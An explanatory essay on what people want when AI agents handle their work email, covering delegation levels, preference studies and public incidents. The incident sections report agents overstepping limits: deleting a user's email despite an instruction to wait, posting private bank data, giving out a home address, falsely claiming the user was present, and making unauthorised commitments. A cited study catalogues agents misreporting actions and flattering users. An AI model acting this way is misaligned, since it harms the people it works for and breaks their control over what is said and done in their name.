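# What people want when an AI agent handles their work email

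## What does handing over work email to an AI agent involve?

An email agent is an AI system that reads and sorts the messages in a person's mailbox, writes replies and, where its settings allow, sends them. Older writing aids only suggested text, and a person decided what to do with it. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) explained the change with an office example in which an agent can in theory receive a coworker's message, work out what its user might want to say, and send the answer on its own. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each released such an agent in the autumn of 2026. Millions of people now face a question that was once for executives with assistants, which is what to hand over.

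The principal is the person on whose behalf the agent reads, writes or sends email. A recipient is anyone who gets a message in the principal's name, including people copied in. Recipients usually have no say in the arrangement. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that came to involve people other than their user. They begin with the single-user assumption, their term for the habit of organizing an assistant's information and authority around one person. Email fits that assumption poorly because it always involves someone else.

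### From an incoming message to a reply

An email agent is built around a large language model, a system that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself, so the software around it supplies tools, which are functions the model can select by name in its output. Nylas' *Build a ChatGPT email plugin*, a guide for software developers, describes a typical set. One function lists messages, and another uses a message's identifier to fetch its full text. When the model outputs a function's name, a server matches the name and calls the mail service.

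An agent starts work when its user makes a request, at a scheduled time, or when a new message arrives. Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, looks through its user's accounts every few hours. Continual checking would hit the subscription's usage limits much faster, according to Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*. An urgent email can therefore wait a few hours before the agent reads it.

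A single email rarely makes sense alone, so the agent next gathers context, including the earlier thread. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists other sources a workplace agent may draw on, including its standing instructions, attached files, stored memory, connected apps and, for some agents, the surrounding Slack channel. These sources contain only what somebody wrote down and connected, so an agreement two colleagues made over lunch is missing unless one of them made a note of it.

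Then the agent must decide whether the message needs the attention of the person it works for, can wait, or is something the agent can handle itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) presents this judgment as the main reason the product is helpful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026) notes Anthropic's warning that Duet may misunderstand a conversation or misjudge its urgency.

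If a reply seems due, the model writes one and then calls another function to send it. In the Nylas example, the sending function requires an address, a subject and a body, and its description includes a note that a human must approve first. The model can act on the principal's other wishes for the message only through what it puts in those three fields, or by not calling the function. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, may show an approval card at this point with the app and the proposed action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that the user can decline the action or allow it once, and that some users can also allow later actions without further prompts.

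### Triage, draft, send

Principals can hand over more or less of this sequence. At the triage level, the agent decides what the principal sees by sorting, summarizing, flagging and filing email. At the drafting level, it writes text for the principal to approve. At the sending level, it sends messages without approval. An agent that delivers an email itself, but only after the principal has read it and clicked a button, is still drafting, because the distinction depends on whether the principal approves the text first, not on whose software transmits it.

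Products divide an agent's permissions differently. The email app Spark has settings called Off, Read, Triage and Send, and Triage includes writing drafts. OpenAI's settings range from asking before every read to allowing all supported actions. OpenAI says that sending an email may need additional review, as may making purchases and deleting files.

Drafting with approval is the common default. OpenAI's workplace agents ask for approval before actions that change anything, though whoever builds the agent can alter this. Duet has to show a message and wait for a yes. Claude's connection to Gmail also asks for approval of each action by default, according to Kylon's *Claude can now send Gmail replies, while Cowork expands to paid plans*, a post on a software vendor's blog. 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* described sending without approval in August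 2026, but the user still had to ask for the reply. On team and enterprise plans, an owner decides whether members may let certain actions run without approval, so the level of delegation for work email is partly the employer's choice.

Spark advises users to move up the levels as their trust grows, first letting the agent read email, then reviewing its drafts for a time, and letting it send once the drafts stop needing edits. This is reasonable, but a draft may also go unedited because the user missed a mistake in it.

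### What people use in late 2026

Meta's Muse launched first, on September 8. Schenck (2026) reported in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that it can draft and send an email once its user authorizes the job, and that a separate agent, Sentinel, helps keep it from doing anything online that the user has not approved. About six weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent and that about a quarter used the service on any given day (Shao). These figures cover every use of Muse, from shopping to exercise plans, so they don't show how many people gave it access to their work email.

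OpenAI's Dots, assistants that take on standing assignments and keep working between chats, followed on September 29. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on December 2 that they were available worldwide on the Plus plan and on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so that a user can copy one into a thread. Recipients could then see the agent in the address line, whereas an agent that works inside the user's own mailbox might not be visible to them.

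Anthropic opened Duet on October 21 as a research preview with a waiting list, for subscribers in the United States. It is the agent aimed most directly at work, built for professionals and small business owners. It sends a short brief each morning and after that is meant to write only when something needs attention. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, shows a simple case of drafting. The user asks Duet to send an investor presentation to a contact named Elena, and Duet writes a short note with the link and asks, "Send from you?" Nearly everything that matters about this email is its content, because Elena just needs the document.

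In *Blame My AI Agent*, technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) describes using all three products on his own inbox, though he does not let them handle his replies. For years he had emptied his inbox by "snoozing" messages, which hides them until later, and he suspects he spent more time managing email than answering it. Now each agent gives him a morning summary. He also had Muse build a running checklist of the messages that need a reply, with any deadlines. At first he kept checking the inbox himself, but by late November he was comfortable leaving that to the agents.

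One user turns down every reply the agent drafts, though he doesn't think the drafts are bad. He wants to know what the agent is telling people in his name and what it might be committing him to, and he finds reviewing drafts a tedious way to find out.

This is one enthusiast's report after a short trial (Muse had been on the market for eleven weeks, Duet for five), and surveys are a better guide to how common his division of labor is. Siegler still writes all his emails himself, which seems cautious, but he lets the agents that sort his mail decide whether he needs to respond at all. He jokes that anyone who has not heard from him should blame them. If an agent leaves a message off the checklist, the person waiting can't tell whether Siegler chose to ignore it. He may also find this error harder to catch than a clumsy draft, because nothing appears on his screen.

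### What an email does besides inform

Siegler's worry about what he might be signing up for concerns an implicit function of email, something a message does for its sender beyond its stated content. Five such functions are common in office life.

- A message keeps up a relationship, through its warmth, its small courtesies and the plain fact that somebody took the time.
- It serves as a signal, an observable act from which others infer something they cannot see, such as care or competence.
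- It commits the sender to something, or carefully leaves a question open.
- It places the sender in front of everyone who will read it, and so it can support or damage face, the public standing that a person claims in an interaction.
- The choice to write at all, when the sender could wait, phone or stay silent, has a meaning of its own.

In the note to Elena, these hardly matter, or they all lead to the same decision. Much of the difficulty in delegating email comes from messages where they conflict.

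### Priya's reply to Tom

In an invented case, a team manager named Priya gets an email from Tom, her peer in another department. He asks whether her team can take over a reporting job from March, and he copies the director they both report to. Next year's budget isn't set, so Priya doesn't know whether she will have enough people for the job.

She likes Tom and will need his help again, so she wants her answer to be friendly. She also wants the director to see her as responsive, but she doesn't want to promise anything before the budget is settled. Nor does she want to hurt her team's standing, since a quick yes may make it look like the place for other departments' chores and a flat no may suggest that it can't cope. She half suspects that she shouldn't write yet, because she could phone Tom and ask why this has come up now and why he copied the director.

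Suppose Priya's agent writes: "Hi Tom, thanks for reaching out. Happy to help with this! Could you send over the details so we can plan for March? Best, Priya."

The reply is well written, friendly and prompt. It answers the question and moves the work along, but never quite says yes. Tom asked for a specific job from a specific month, though, and the reply cheerfully mentions planning for that month. He and the director can fairly take it as agreement, and the director may consider the problem solved. If the budget then falls short, Priya will have to withdraw in front of both of them and will lose more goodwill with Tom than if she had answered carefully at the start. That would undermine both wishes the reply seemed to satisfy, because the early warmth would lead to a quarrel in February and the director would see a manager who responds fast and then backs out. The reply also hurts her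 standing, since she has in effect accepted another department's work without asking for anything in return. The phone call is much less useful now that a written answer exists.

An agent could easily write this draft, because Tom's email contains a clear request and the draft satisfies it. Among the hazards of the single-user assumption, Chen and colleagues mention systems that treat a third party's words as the primary user's input. A model that tries to meet Tom's request makes roughly that mistake. It may also lack access to the facts that would have warned it. Priya's files might include the state of the budget, but they almost certainly don't include her sense of how the director regards her team.

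The safeguards the companies describe would probably not stop the "Happy to help" message either. Anthropic added an automatic filter to Duet that checks each message for leaks of sensitive information, and Meta's Sentinel checks for actions the user has not approved. The message leaks nothing sensitive, and it is authorized if Priya has approved it or given her agent permission to send messages.

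How much Priya delegates affects who has a chance to notice the problem. If the agent only does triage, it might list Tom's email as a routine request to answer by Friday. Priya would write her own reply, though the summary might not show her that the director was copied. If the agent drafts the reply, she sees it beside a send button, probably among a dozen other drafts, and has to find the fault in a message that reads well. If the agent also sends the reply, Tom and the director receive it before she has seen it.

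It might be better for Priya to call Tom, then send him two lines that the director can also see, saying that it was good to talk and that she'll get back to him once they know the budget. But this depends on things outside the thread. If the director had suggested the move to Tom, a private call could look like she was trying to get around the decision, and Priya would do better to answer both of them in writing the same day.

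## What do people say they want, and what do their choices show?

Priya's case is invented, so it isn't evidence of what people in her position want. Researchers can ask people what matters to them, which gives a stated preference, or infer it from their choices, which gives a revealed preference. On email, the two methods give partly different answers, and some of the difference comes from how researchers phrase their questions.

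SurveyMonkey (2026) polled workers in August and found that 29% used AI at work every day. Of those daily users, 49% used it to write emails and messages, compared with 33% of weekly users. About one worker in seven is therefore a daily user who writes messages with AI. Use is weak evidence of what people want, because someone with 80 unread emails may accept help they would rather not need.

### How much of a task people would hand over

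For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 US adults directly what they would want AI to do. The survey ran between April and July 2026, and all participants had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 short task descriptions, five for each of nine areas of life, and each person judged one randomly chosen task per area. In the main question, they asked people to suppose that an AI system could do the whole task, then rate how much of the task they would want the system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

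Communication had a mean score of 2.37, just behind travel at 2.40. People wanted AI to do the entire task in 25.3% of communication judgments, the highest share of any area. For workplace tasks, the mean was 1.96 and the share was only 11.1%. Work email belongs to both areas, so these figures seem to conflict on how much of it people want AI to handle.

The task descriptions explain some of this. The communication tasks were drafting messages, translating, summarizing conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service. The workplace tasks were expense claims, job applications, screening applicants, checking computer logs for security threats, and drafting personnel messages such as performance reviews or requests for a pay adjustment. Only one task in each area mainly involves drafting messages. Wheeler and colleagues give no separate score for email because on average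 fewer than 60 people judged each task, which they considered too few for comparing tasks. Translation and scheduling may well have raised the communication figures. When people described how they wanted the AI to work, 70.4% of the answers about translation and 76.8% of those about scheduling asked it to do the task itself, compared with 48.0% across all tasks.

The researchers also estimated how several factors related to willingness to delegate, holding the others constant. Trust in the agent had the strongest relationship. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 0.47-point increase in willingness to delegate. Wanting the AI to take the lead in joint work came next, at 0.20 points, though this is close to wanting to delegate. People were also more willing to delegate if they had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less willing if they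 worried that life would become less fulfilling.

Neither concern about privacy nor a task's effect on the well-being of people the respondent cared about was independently related to delegation. The survey had no direct question about recipients. The well-being question was the closest, and Priya may not count the director among the people she cares about. The trust question is also limited for email, because respondents were asked how much they trusted an agent "to complete this task". An agent can complete a reply to Tom while agreeing to something Priya wanted to leave open.

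### Who has the last word

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work but a person still approves it or makes the final decision. They base this partly on answers to an open question about how the AI should perform the task. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any.

Their own counts only partly support this. The most common request, in 66.2% of 2,156 usable answers, was for assistance, such as suggestions, explanations or help alongside the person. Another 48.0% of answers asked the AI to do the task itself, but this overlaps with the first group, since 25.6% asked for both. So about 41% wanted help without asking the AI to do the task, and about 22% wanted the task done without asking for help. Only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or the final say for themselves,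 so few people described an agent that acts and then waits for permission.

The authors' reading can reasonably be defended. Someone who writes "help me" probably assumes that they will make the decision and sees no need to say so. People also gave higher trust ratings to a human working with AI (3.43 out of 5) than to an AI agent alone (3.02). The open question went only to people who wanted at least some AI involvement, which left out those who may have felt most strongly about control.

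Asking people directly about approval produces a much larger number. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) describes a survey of 1,442 Australian adults by the research firm Conjointly. Half would not let an agent do any of ten common activities without checking with them first. Only 25% would let it add items to a shopping list unsupervised, and that was the most accepted activity. But 51% would not consider using a personal agent at all, so many of these answers may reflect a dislike of agents more than a wish to approve their actions.

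The share of people who want to approve emails before an agent sends them is probably between 8.8% and half, and it likely depends on the email. Few people mention approval unless someone brings it up, so an agent should not treat instructions that leave it out as permission to send.

### Which emails people want help with

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked fifty people who regularly handle email at work to imagine they were project managers at a large technology company. The participants saw pairs of incoming email requests and picked the one in each pair for which they would rather have an AI-written draft.

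The 16 requests covered every combination of four features: urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from a more or less important sender, and routine or new. In one, a director needs an updated slide for a call in an hour. In another, the chief legal officer wants a comprehensive transition plan by the end of next month. Each person made 15 choices, for a total of 750.

To turn these choices into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each request a strength. In this model, a request's chance of winning a pairing is its strength divided by the sum of the two requests' strengths. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

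Effort predicted the ranking best, with a rank correlation (rho) of 0.597. This means that the eight hard requests ranked on average five and a half places higher than the eight easy ones. Urgency had a correlation of about zero. Requests from important senders ranked a little over two places higher than the others, as did routine requests, but with only 16 requests these differences could be chance.

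Yet when participants ranked the four features themselves, they put urgency first on average. In their written reflections, 66% mentioned urgency and 32% mentioned effort. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are stressful and therefore easy to remember, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test either.

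### How large the gap is

Lai and colleagues overstate their result when they call it a complete inversion of preferences. The mean ranks were 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, so effort was a close second. The form listed urgency first, then effort, sender and type of request. The researchers' final ranking has the same order, so the list may have influenced some participants. The question was also ambiguous, because it asked how important each feature was for "an email worth drafting". A participant could take that to mean an email that deserves a prompt reply, whether or not AI writes it.

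The researchers counted complexity (26% of written reflections) and length (18%) separately from effort (32%), although both make an email hard to write. People may therefore have been more aware of effort than the 32% suggests.

The researchers then tested how well simple rules could predict the 750 choices. Each rule gave the four features fixed weights.

| Rule | Weights | Correct predictions |
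|---|---|---|
| Always guess the more common outcome | None | 55.2% |
| Stated preferences | Urgency 40%, effort 30%, sender 20%, type 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% each | 58.9% |
| Behavior | Effort 55%, sender 22.5%, type 22.5%, urgency 0% | 61.3% |

The behavioral rule correctly predicted 27 more of the 750 choices than the stated rule did, a difference of 3.6 percentage points, or about half a choice per participant. The difference is statistically significant, but the behavioral rule had an advantage because the researchers derived its weights from the same choices it then had to predict. The stated rule correctly predicted only nine fewer choices than equal weights did, and it still beat the simplest baseline.

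People's accounts of what they want still have some value despite this result. Even the behavioral rule mispredicted almost four in ten choices, so whatever else guided these people lay largely outside the four features. An average may also hide some of the effects of urgency. Participants seemed more interested in AI drafts for urgent routine requests than for urgent new ones, although the difference was not statistically significant.

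The gap was similarly small in an experiment with real money. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. An agent that saw a person's past choices matched 74% of their later ones. An agent that read the person's instructions matched 71%, and one that knew nothing about the person matched 65%.

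People wrote short instructions, averaging 239 characters. When an AI model wrote much longer instructions based on the same past choices, the match rose to 73%, about the same as when the agent was given the choices themselves. This suggests that people left out much of what they could have put into words about their preferences. They were also poor at judging which method suited them. When one agent did better than the other, 56% of people picked the better one, which was not reliably above chance. Instructions for email may well be harder to write, because an email always has a recipient, while a lottery affects only the person choosing.

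The size of the gap also depends on what researchers measure. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed records of 1,396 people who had said how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity in AI responses, and had then rated real responses. When the researchers measured these qualities by features of the text, such as numbers and capitalized words as a sign of factual content, people's priorities hardly predicted their ratings. But people who valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that other people perceived as strong in it. Specific requests were also informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when they rated later ones.

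Something similar could easily happen with email. Someone who asks for warm messages may mean it, but a researcher who measures warmth by counting exclamation marks could wrongly conclude that that person doesn't care about warmth.

Lai and colleagues recommend that assistants learn from people's behavior, such as which suggestions they accept, instead of asking them to fill in settings. But behavior is also an incomplete guide to what people want. Someone who accepts a draft at six in the evening may only have found it good enough to stop working.

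### What teachers keep for themselves

These studies provide little evidence about why a person would keep a task. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, along with four administrators and one student. They asked people about their own jobs and their reasons, and recorded how much AI help each teacher accepted with twelve kinds of work.

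Nine teachers accepted AI drafts or more substantial help with lesson plans. None accepted an AI draft of a plan's learning objectives, and eleven kept AI out of encouragement and emotional support. Farooq and colleagues argue that teachers delegate work when something outside the AI, such as a textbook or a marking guide, defines a correct result and the teacher can check the output against it. One teacher found that only three or four questions in a twelve-question AI exam paper matched the textbook. He kept using AI for exam papers and checked them against the book.

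Quiz marking was an exception. Quizzes have answer keys, so AI marking is easy to check, and six teachers accepted substantial help or drafts. But three teachers, all at government schools, refused any AI help. Teachers at these schools expected students to look for evidence of their teacher's own effort, and AI marking would not have provided it even if every mark was right.

The teachers were divided on using AI to write to parents, the task closest to work email. Three accepted a draft that they would edit, two wanted only ideas or checking, and two wanted no AI. One teacher's answer depended on the message, and the interviews did not establish a position for the other five. A teacher at a school run by a nonprofit expected that parents who discovered an AI-written message would conclude that the school did not care about their child.

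Teachers can write down some of what they know about a student. One of the two teachers who accepted AI help with encouragement first gave the AI the personal information the message should convey, then considered the wording. This suggests that private knowledge doesn't always rule out delegation, though someone has to put it into words.

Thirteen teachers are too few to show how common any of these views is. The researchers also relied on what teachers said they did, and only one researcher coded the interviews. Still, the teachers' reasons are useful because they concern the recipients. Priya has no answer key for her reply to Tom, so she would have to check a draft against what she knows about him, the director and the budget, most of which is in her head. The teachers' reasoning suggests that she would write this email herself, or at least explain the situation to the agent before accepting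 its wording.

### What the reply has to achieve

This research mostly covers which tasks people would delegate or want help with, and hardly touches on what a message has to achieve once it is sent. In one of the 16 requests in Lai and colleagues' study, for example, a senior product lead asks for quick confirmation that the project manager's team can fit in an unplanned customer session tomorrow. The lead needs the answer immediately to promise the session to the client.

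The researchers classed this request as low effort, which is fair if effort means the work of writing the reply. But agreeing commits the team to a client, and a blunt refusal could annoy a senior colleague. Participants only chose whether they would rather have an AI draft for this request or for another. They never saw a reply, so they couldn't object that it promised too much or sounded cold.

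Most of the requests that counted as hard to answer called for a report, a plan or a summary, so the preference for help with effort may largely be a preference for help with long documents. Priya's reply to Tom might be two lines long, and she might never think to ask for help with it. An agent allowed to handle simple emails could answer Tom's email anyway, because a short reply looks easy.

Participants rarely mentioned sensitivity. Only 4.8% of their explanations mentioned avoiding AI for risky or sensitive tasks, and only 8% of their later reflections (four people) mentioned a need for a personal touch or nuance. Lai and colleagues take the 4.8% figure as a sign that worries about sensitivity do not dominate people's decisions when they can check the draft. That may be true, but the requests gave people little to worry about. None of them involved an upset person, a broken promise or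 a director copied in.

Wheeler and colleagues' survey gave people even less detail. It described the email task as "Drafting messages, emails, or daily chat responses", with no recipient and no history between the people involved. Someone who wanted AI to do the entire task may have pictured a note confirming a dentist's appointment, which Priya would probably be glad to hand over too.

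## What have email agents got wrong so far?

The people in these studies judged imagined tasks, while people whose agents have already sent or deleted something have more specific complaints. In several of the public cases, the agent did roughly what someone had asked but broke an expectation that nobody had thought to write down.

### "I love you" as a safe answer

Software misjudged email replies well before it could send them. Google's Smart Reply, which Kannan, Kurach and colleagues described in a 2016 paper of that name, read an incoming email and offered three short answers for the user to tap. An early prototype suggested "I love you" in response to almost anything. Greg Corrado, a scientist at Google, explained in 2015 that his team had trained the system to produce likely replies. People write "I love you" in many emails, so it was a safe suggestion when the model could extract little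 from a message.

Suppose, for example, that "I love you" makes up 2% of all replies and "I'll send the slides tonight" makes up 0.01%. When an email asks about a presentation, the model gives the reply about slides a probability of 0.5%, which is 50 times its usual rate, and leaves "I love you" at 2%. If the system ranks replies by probability alone, "I love you" still comes first. Google's team corrected for this by adjusting each reply's probability for how common the reply was in general. In this example, dividing each reply's probability by its usual rate gives "I love you" a score of 1 and the reply about slides a score of 50.

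The correction made replies more relevant, but a relevant reply can still be wrong for the person sending it. For example, "Happy to help with this!" fits Tom's request very well. Smart Reply also left the decision to a person, who could reject the suggestion and type something else.

### Lost instructions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, asked an agent to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw that people can run on their own computers, began deleting her email anyway. A screenshot on the blog of the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows Yue writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" two minutes later, while the commands kept running. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

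Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a long job gets too big, the software replaces older parts with a shorter version. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the shorter version left out the instruction to wait.

The story grew as people retold it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says it deleted thousands of messages. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a conference speaker's claim that it deleted the entire inbox. That claim is exaggerated, since the most drastic command in Yue's screenshot spared recent messages and those on a list to keep.

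This failure had little to do with tact, because Yue had said exactly what she wanted and left unsaid only that the instruction should last as long as the job. A setting that required a click before deletion would also have protected her, because it sits outside the text that the software shortens.

Yue's case raises a doubt about the usual advice to extend an agent's permissions as trust grows. She had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well, before she gave it the real one. She called this a rookie mistake, which seems too harsh, because the trial could not have revealed a fault that appears only when there is too much email. The agent could lose a subtler instruction in the same way, such as Priya's wish to promise nothing before the budget is settled, if she had stated it only in the conversation.

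### The wrong audience

Around the start of October 2026, Grok Bot, an "AI teammate" from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, posted Shane Mac's bank balances to his company's executive Slack channel under his name. Mac, a technology founder and investor, had connected his bank account to the bot. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified*, describes the post as a "monthly financial audit" that included details of a home gym Mac was building in a barn, down to the septic tank drains. When Mac protested, the bot replied that it was at fault and went to delete the post if it was still up, though people may already have read it.

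Mac complained that an agent's monthly review of his spending contained real figures and that his team could see them. The review was a sensible thing for an agent to produce, but he expected a report on his money to come only to him, and few people would think to specify that.

Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, traces the leak to two agents that shared one cloud computer. Sharing would explain how an agent that could post to Slack had access to private figures, but it does not fully explain why the agent posted them. A human assistant who found the boss's bank statement on a shared office printer would not pin it to the notice board. Still, separating the two agents' files would probably have prevented the leak without any improvement in the model's judgment, so the case is partly an ordinary security fault.

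In July 2026, an agent acting for a user, Xiao Ma, put three lawyers in the same email thread. Whatever the instruction was, a shared thread shows each lawyer who the others are and what the client has told them. Someone comparing lawyers, or using them for separate matters, would normally write to each one separately. An agent can make this mistake even if the text of its email is fine.

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw to send him a news digest at 5:30 each morning, and then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. It sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Boyd presumably did not mean access to iMessage as a request to send so many messages. The random contacts were certainly the wrong recipients, but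 the number of messages to Boyd and his wife looks more like the result of a program stuck in a loop than a misjudgment about who should receive what. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said of the software that "it's simply not done yet", according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026).

In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reported a user's account of ChatGPT emailing the FBI from a linked Gmail account without permission. If that happened, choosing to contact the FBI on someone else's behalf was a serious decision. The evidence is weaker than in Yue's case because it rests on the user's claim, whereas a screenshot shows the commands Yue's agent ran and her attempts to stop them.

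### A goal taken literally

AI Village is a public experiment that gives AI agents computers, Google accounts and a shared goal, and then publishes what they do. Sage, a nonprofit, built it to see how well agents cope with open-ended work. In the autumn of 2025, one goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible, and another was to build a popular puzzle game. Over two weeks, the agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. The project reported that most of these emails contained factual errors or inventions (quoted in Willison, 2025, *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*). The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails reached no one. According to an AI-written summary of the poverty campaign on AI Digest, the project's website, the agents emailed more than 50 charities and received no replies.

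On Christmas Day the goal was "Do random acts of kindness". Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, began thanking well-known programmers. It found an email address for Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, in the data attached to a code change on the code-sharing site GitHub, and sent him six paragraphs of thanks. Within the same half hour it also thanked Guido van Rossum and Anders Hejlsberg, who created other widely used languages. Another agent thanked a teaching nonprofit and added that no reply was needed.

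Pike was furious and said so in public. The goal came with an unstated expectation that a kindness should be welcome to its recipient. Willison recovered the agent's logs, which list four checks that the email to Pike had gone out: the agent had clicked the send button, a confirmation had appeared, the count of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59, and the email was at the top of the list.

Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied that the emails had probably wasted very little of anyone's time, though the reaction was more negative than the team would have predicted. His team told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and he conceded that it should have done so when they began writing to charities. He is probably right about the time, but Pike objected to a machine thanking him at all, on behalf of an industry whose harm to the planet and society appalls him. Many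 people find thanks from a machine empty, but few share Pike's objection to the whole industry, so his anger is a poor guide to how an average recipient would feel.

Willison thinks the errors in the emails matter less than the fact that no human reviewed them before they reached strangers. That seems right, since the Christmas email to Pike appears to have described his career correctly and still offended him. Unlike agents that handle someone's work email, these agents wrote under their own names, with a notice that they were AI systems, and no individual's reputation depended on the result. Even so, some readers blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment, because its model's name was on the message. Someone whose agent sends email under their name should expect at least as much blame.

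In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, reports that Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address when asked. The buyer arrived late at night and got the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb wasn't there and didn't know about the arrangement.

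Each of these messages was what the buyer wanted to hear, and each moved the sale along. Robb had not said so, but he expected to know about any visit to his house, and he expected his agent not to make up where he was. Like the agent that wrote Priya's draft, his agent satisfied the recipient by acting against the interests of the person it worked for. Robb had authorized the sale, so checking only whether he had approved the task would not have caught the problem, and he would have needed a chance to approve the messages.

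Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small startup in San Francisco, asked his agent one evening in January to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated by text message with a businessman in Switzerland and secured a slot in exchange for a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman couldn't pay. The organizers threatened to bar him, and he ended up spending nearly €4,000 just to attend. The case partly resembles Yue's, because The Star reports that the deal went against his original instructions. But the agent also pursued the slot without regard for other things he cared about, including his reputation with the people he hoped to impress at Davos.

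Mac's team, the buyer at Robb's door and the organizers in Davos all learned or came to believe something that the agent's user would not have wanted them to. These failures concern the implicit functions of a message: who sees it, what it commits the sender to and whether it should exist. The deletion of Yue's emails did not involve these functions, but it could have been just as harmful.

### What agent users complain about

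*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger collection of failures and gives a different picture of what usually goes wrong. The researchers searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They excluded cases where the agent simply lacked the ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They built a list of failure types by reading posts, used a language model to find types they had missed, and then had a model label the full set. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, which the researchers sorted into 23 types and seven groups.

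| Group | An example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Running on long after progress stops | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignoring an explicit instruction | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reporting an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | Taking a serious step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | Sounding more certain than it should | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | Passing on private data | 2.5% |
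| Deceptive optimization | Passing a check but missing its purpose | 1.9% |

Yue's case easily fits this list, because the agent ignored an instruction and took a serious step without asking. Mac's fits as an exposure of information. Pike's doesn't obviously fit, because the agent that thanked him stayed within its goal, followed its instructions and truthfully reported sending the email.

None of the 23 types describes an agent that is curt with a colleague or bothers a stranger. Even the four types in the group called social norms concern how an agent treats its own user: false confidence, giving in to the user against the evidence, flattery, and grading its own work too generously. The omission is probably because most of the forums discuss coding or the models themselves, and code isn't addressed to someone who might be offended. Mittal and colleagues also looked for forums about writing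 and administrative work, but those had fewer than 100 members and little activity.

Adherence failures fell from about 31% of complaints to 21% over the 18 months. The researchers suggest that models have become better at following instructions. If so, failures like Yue's may become rarer, but that wouldn't help Pike or Robb's buyer much. The share could also have fallen because people complained more about other things.

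### What goes unreported

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who used agents heavily, nearly half of them software engineers. They first asked each person to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers meant, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 types. Each person then read short scenarios for five types and said whether they had experienced them. For each of the 23 types, at least one person said they had.

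The difference is clearest for flattery, which 13 of the 16 people who read about it had experienced, but none of the 73 had mentioned when asked for an example. Small social faults are apparently common and easy to forget. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was also almost uncorrelated with how many people in the survey had experienced it (the rank correlation was 0.03). Only 14 to 17 people judged each type of failure, so the individual figures are rough, but the small samples alone don't explain the gap for flattery.

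The survey participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Only one of the 14 people who read about exposure of information had experienced it. Leaks may be rare, or users may seldom find out about them. Mac found out because the leak was in a channel he could read. If the same figures had gone to a supplier in an email attachment, he might never have known.

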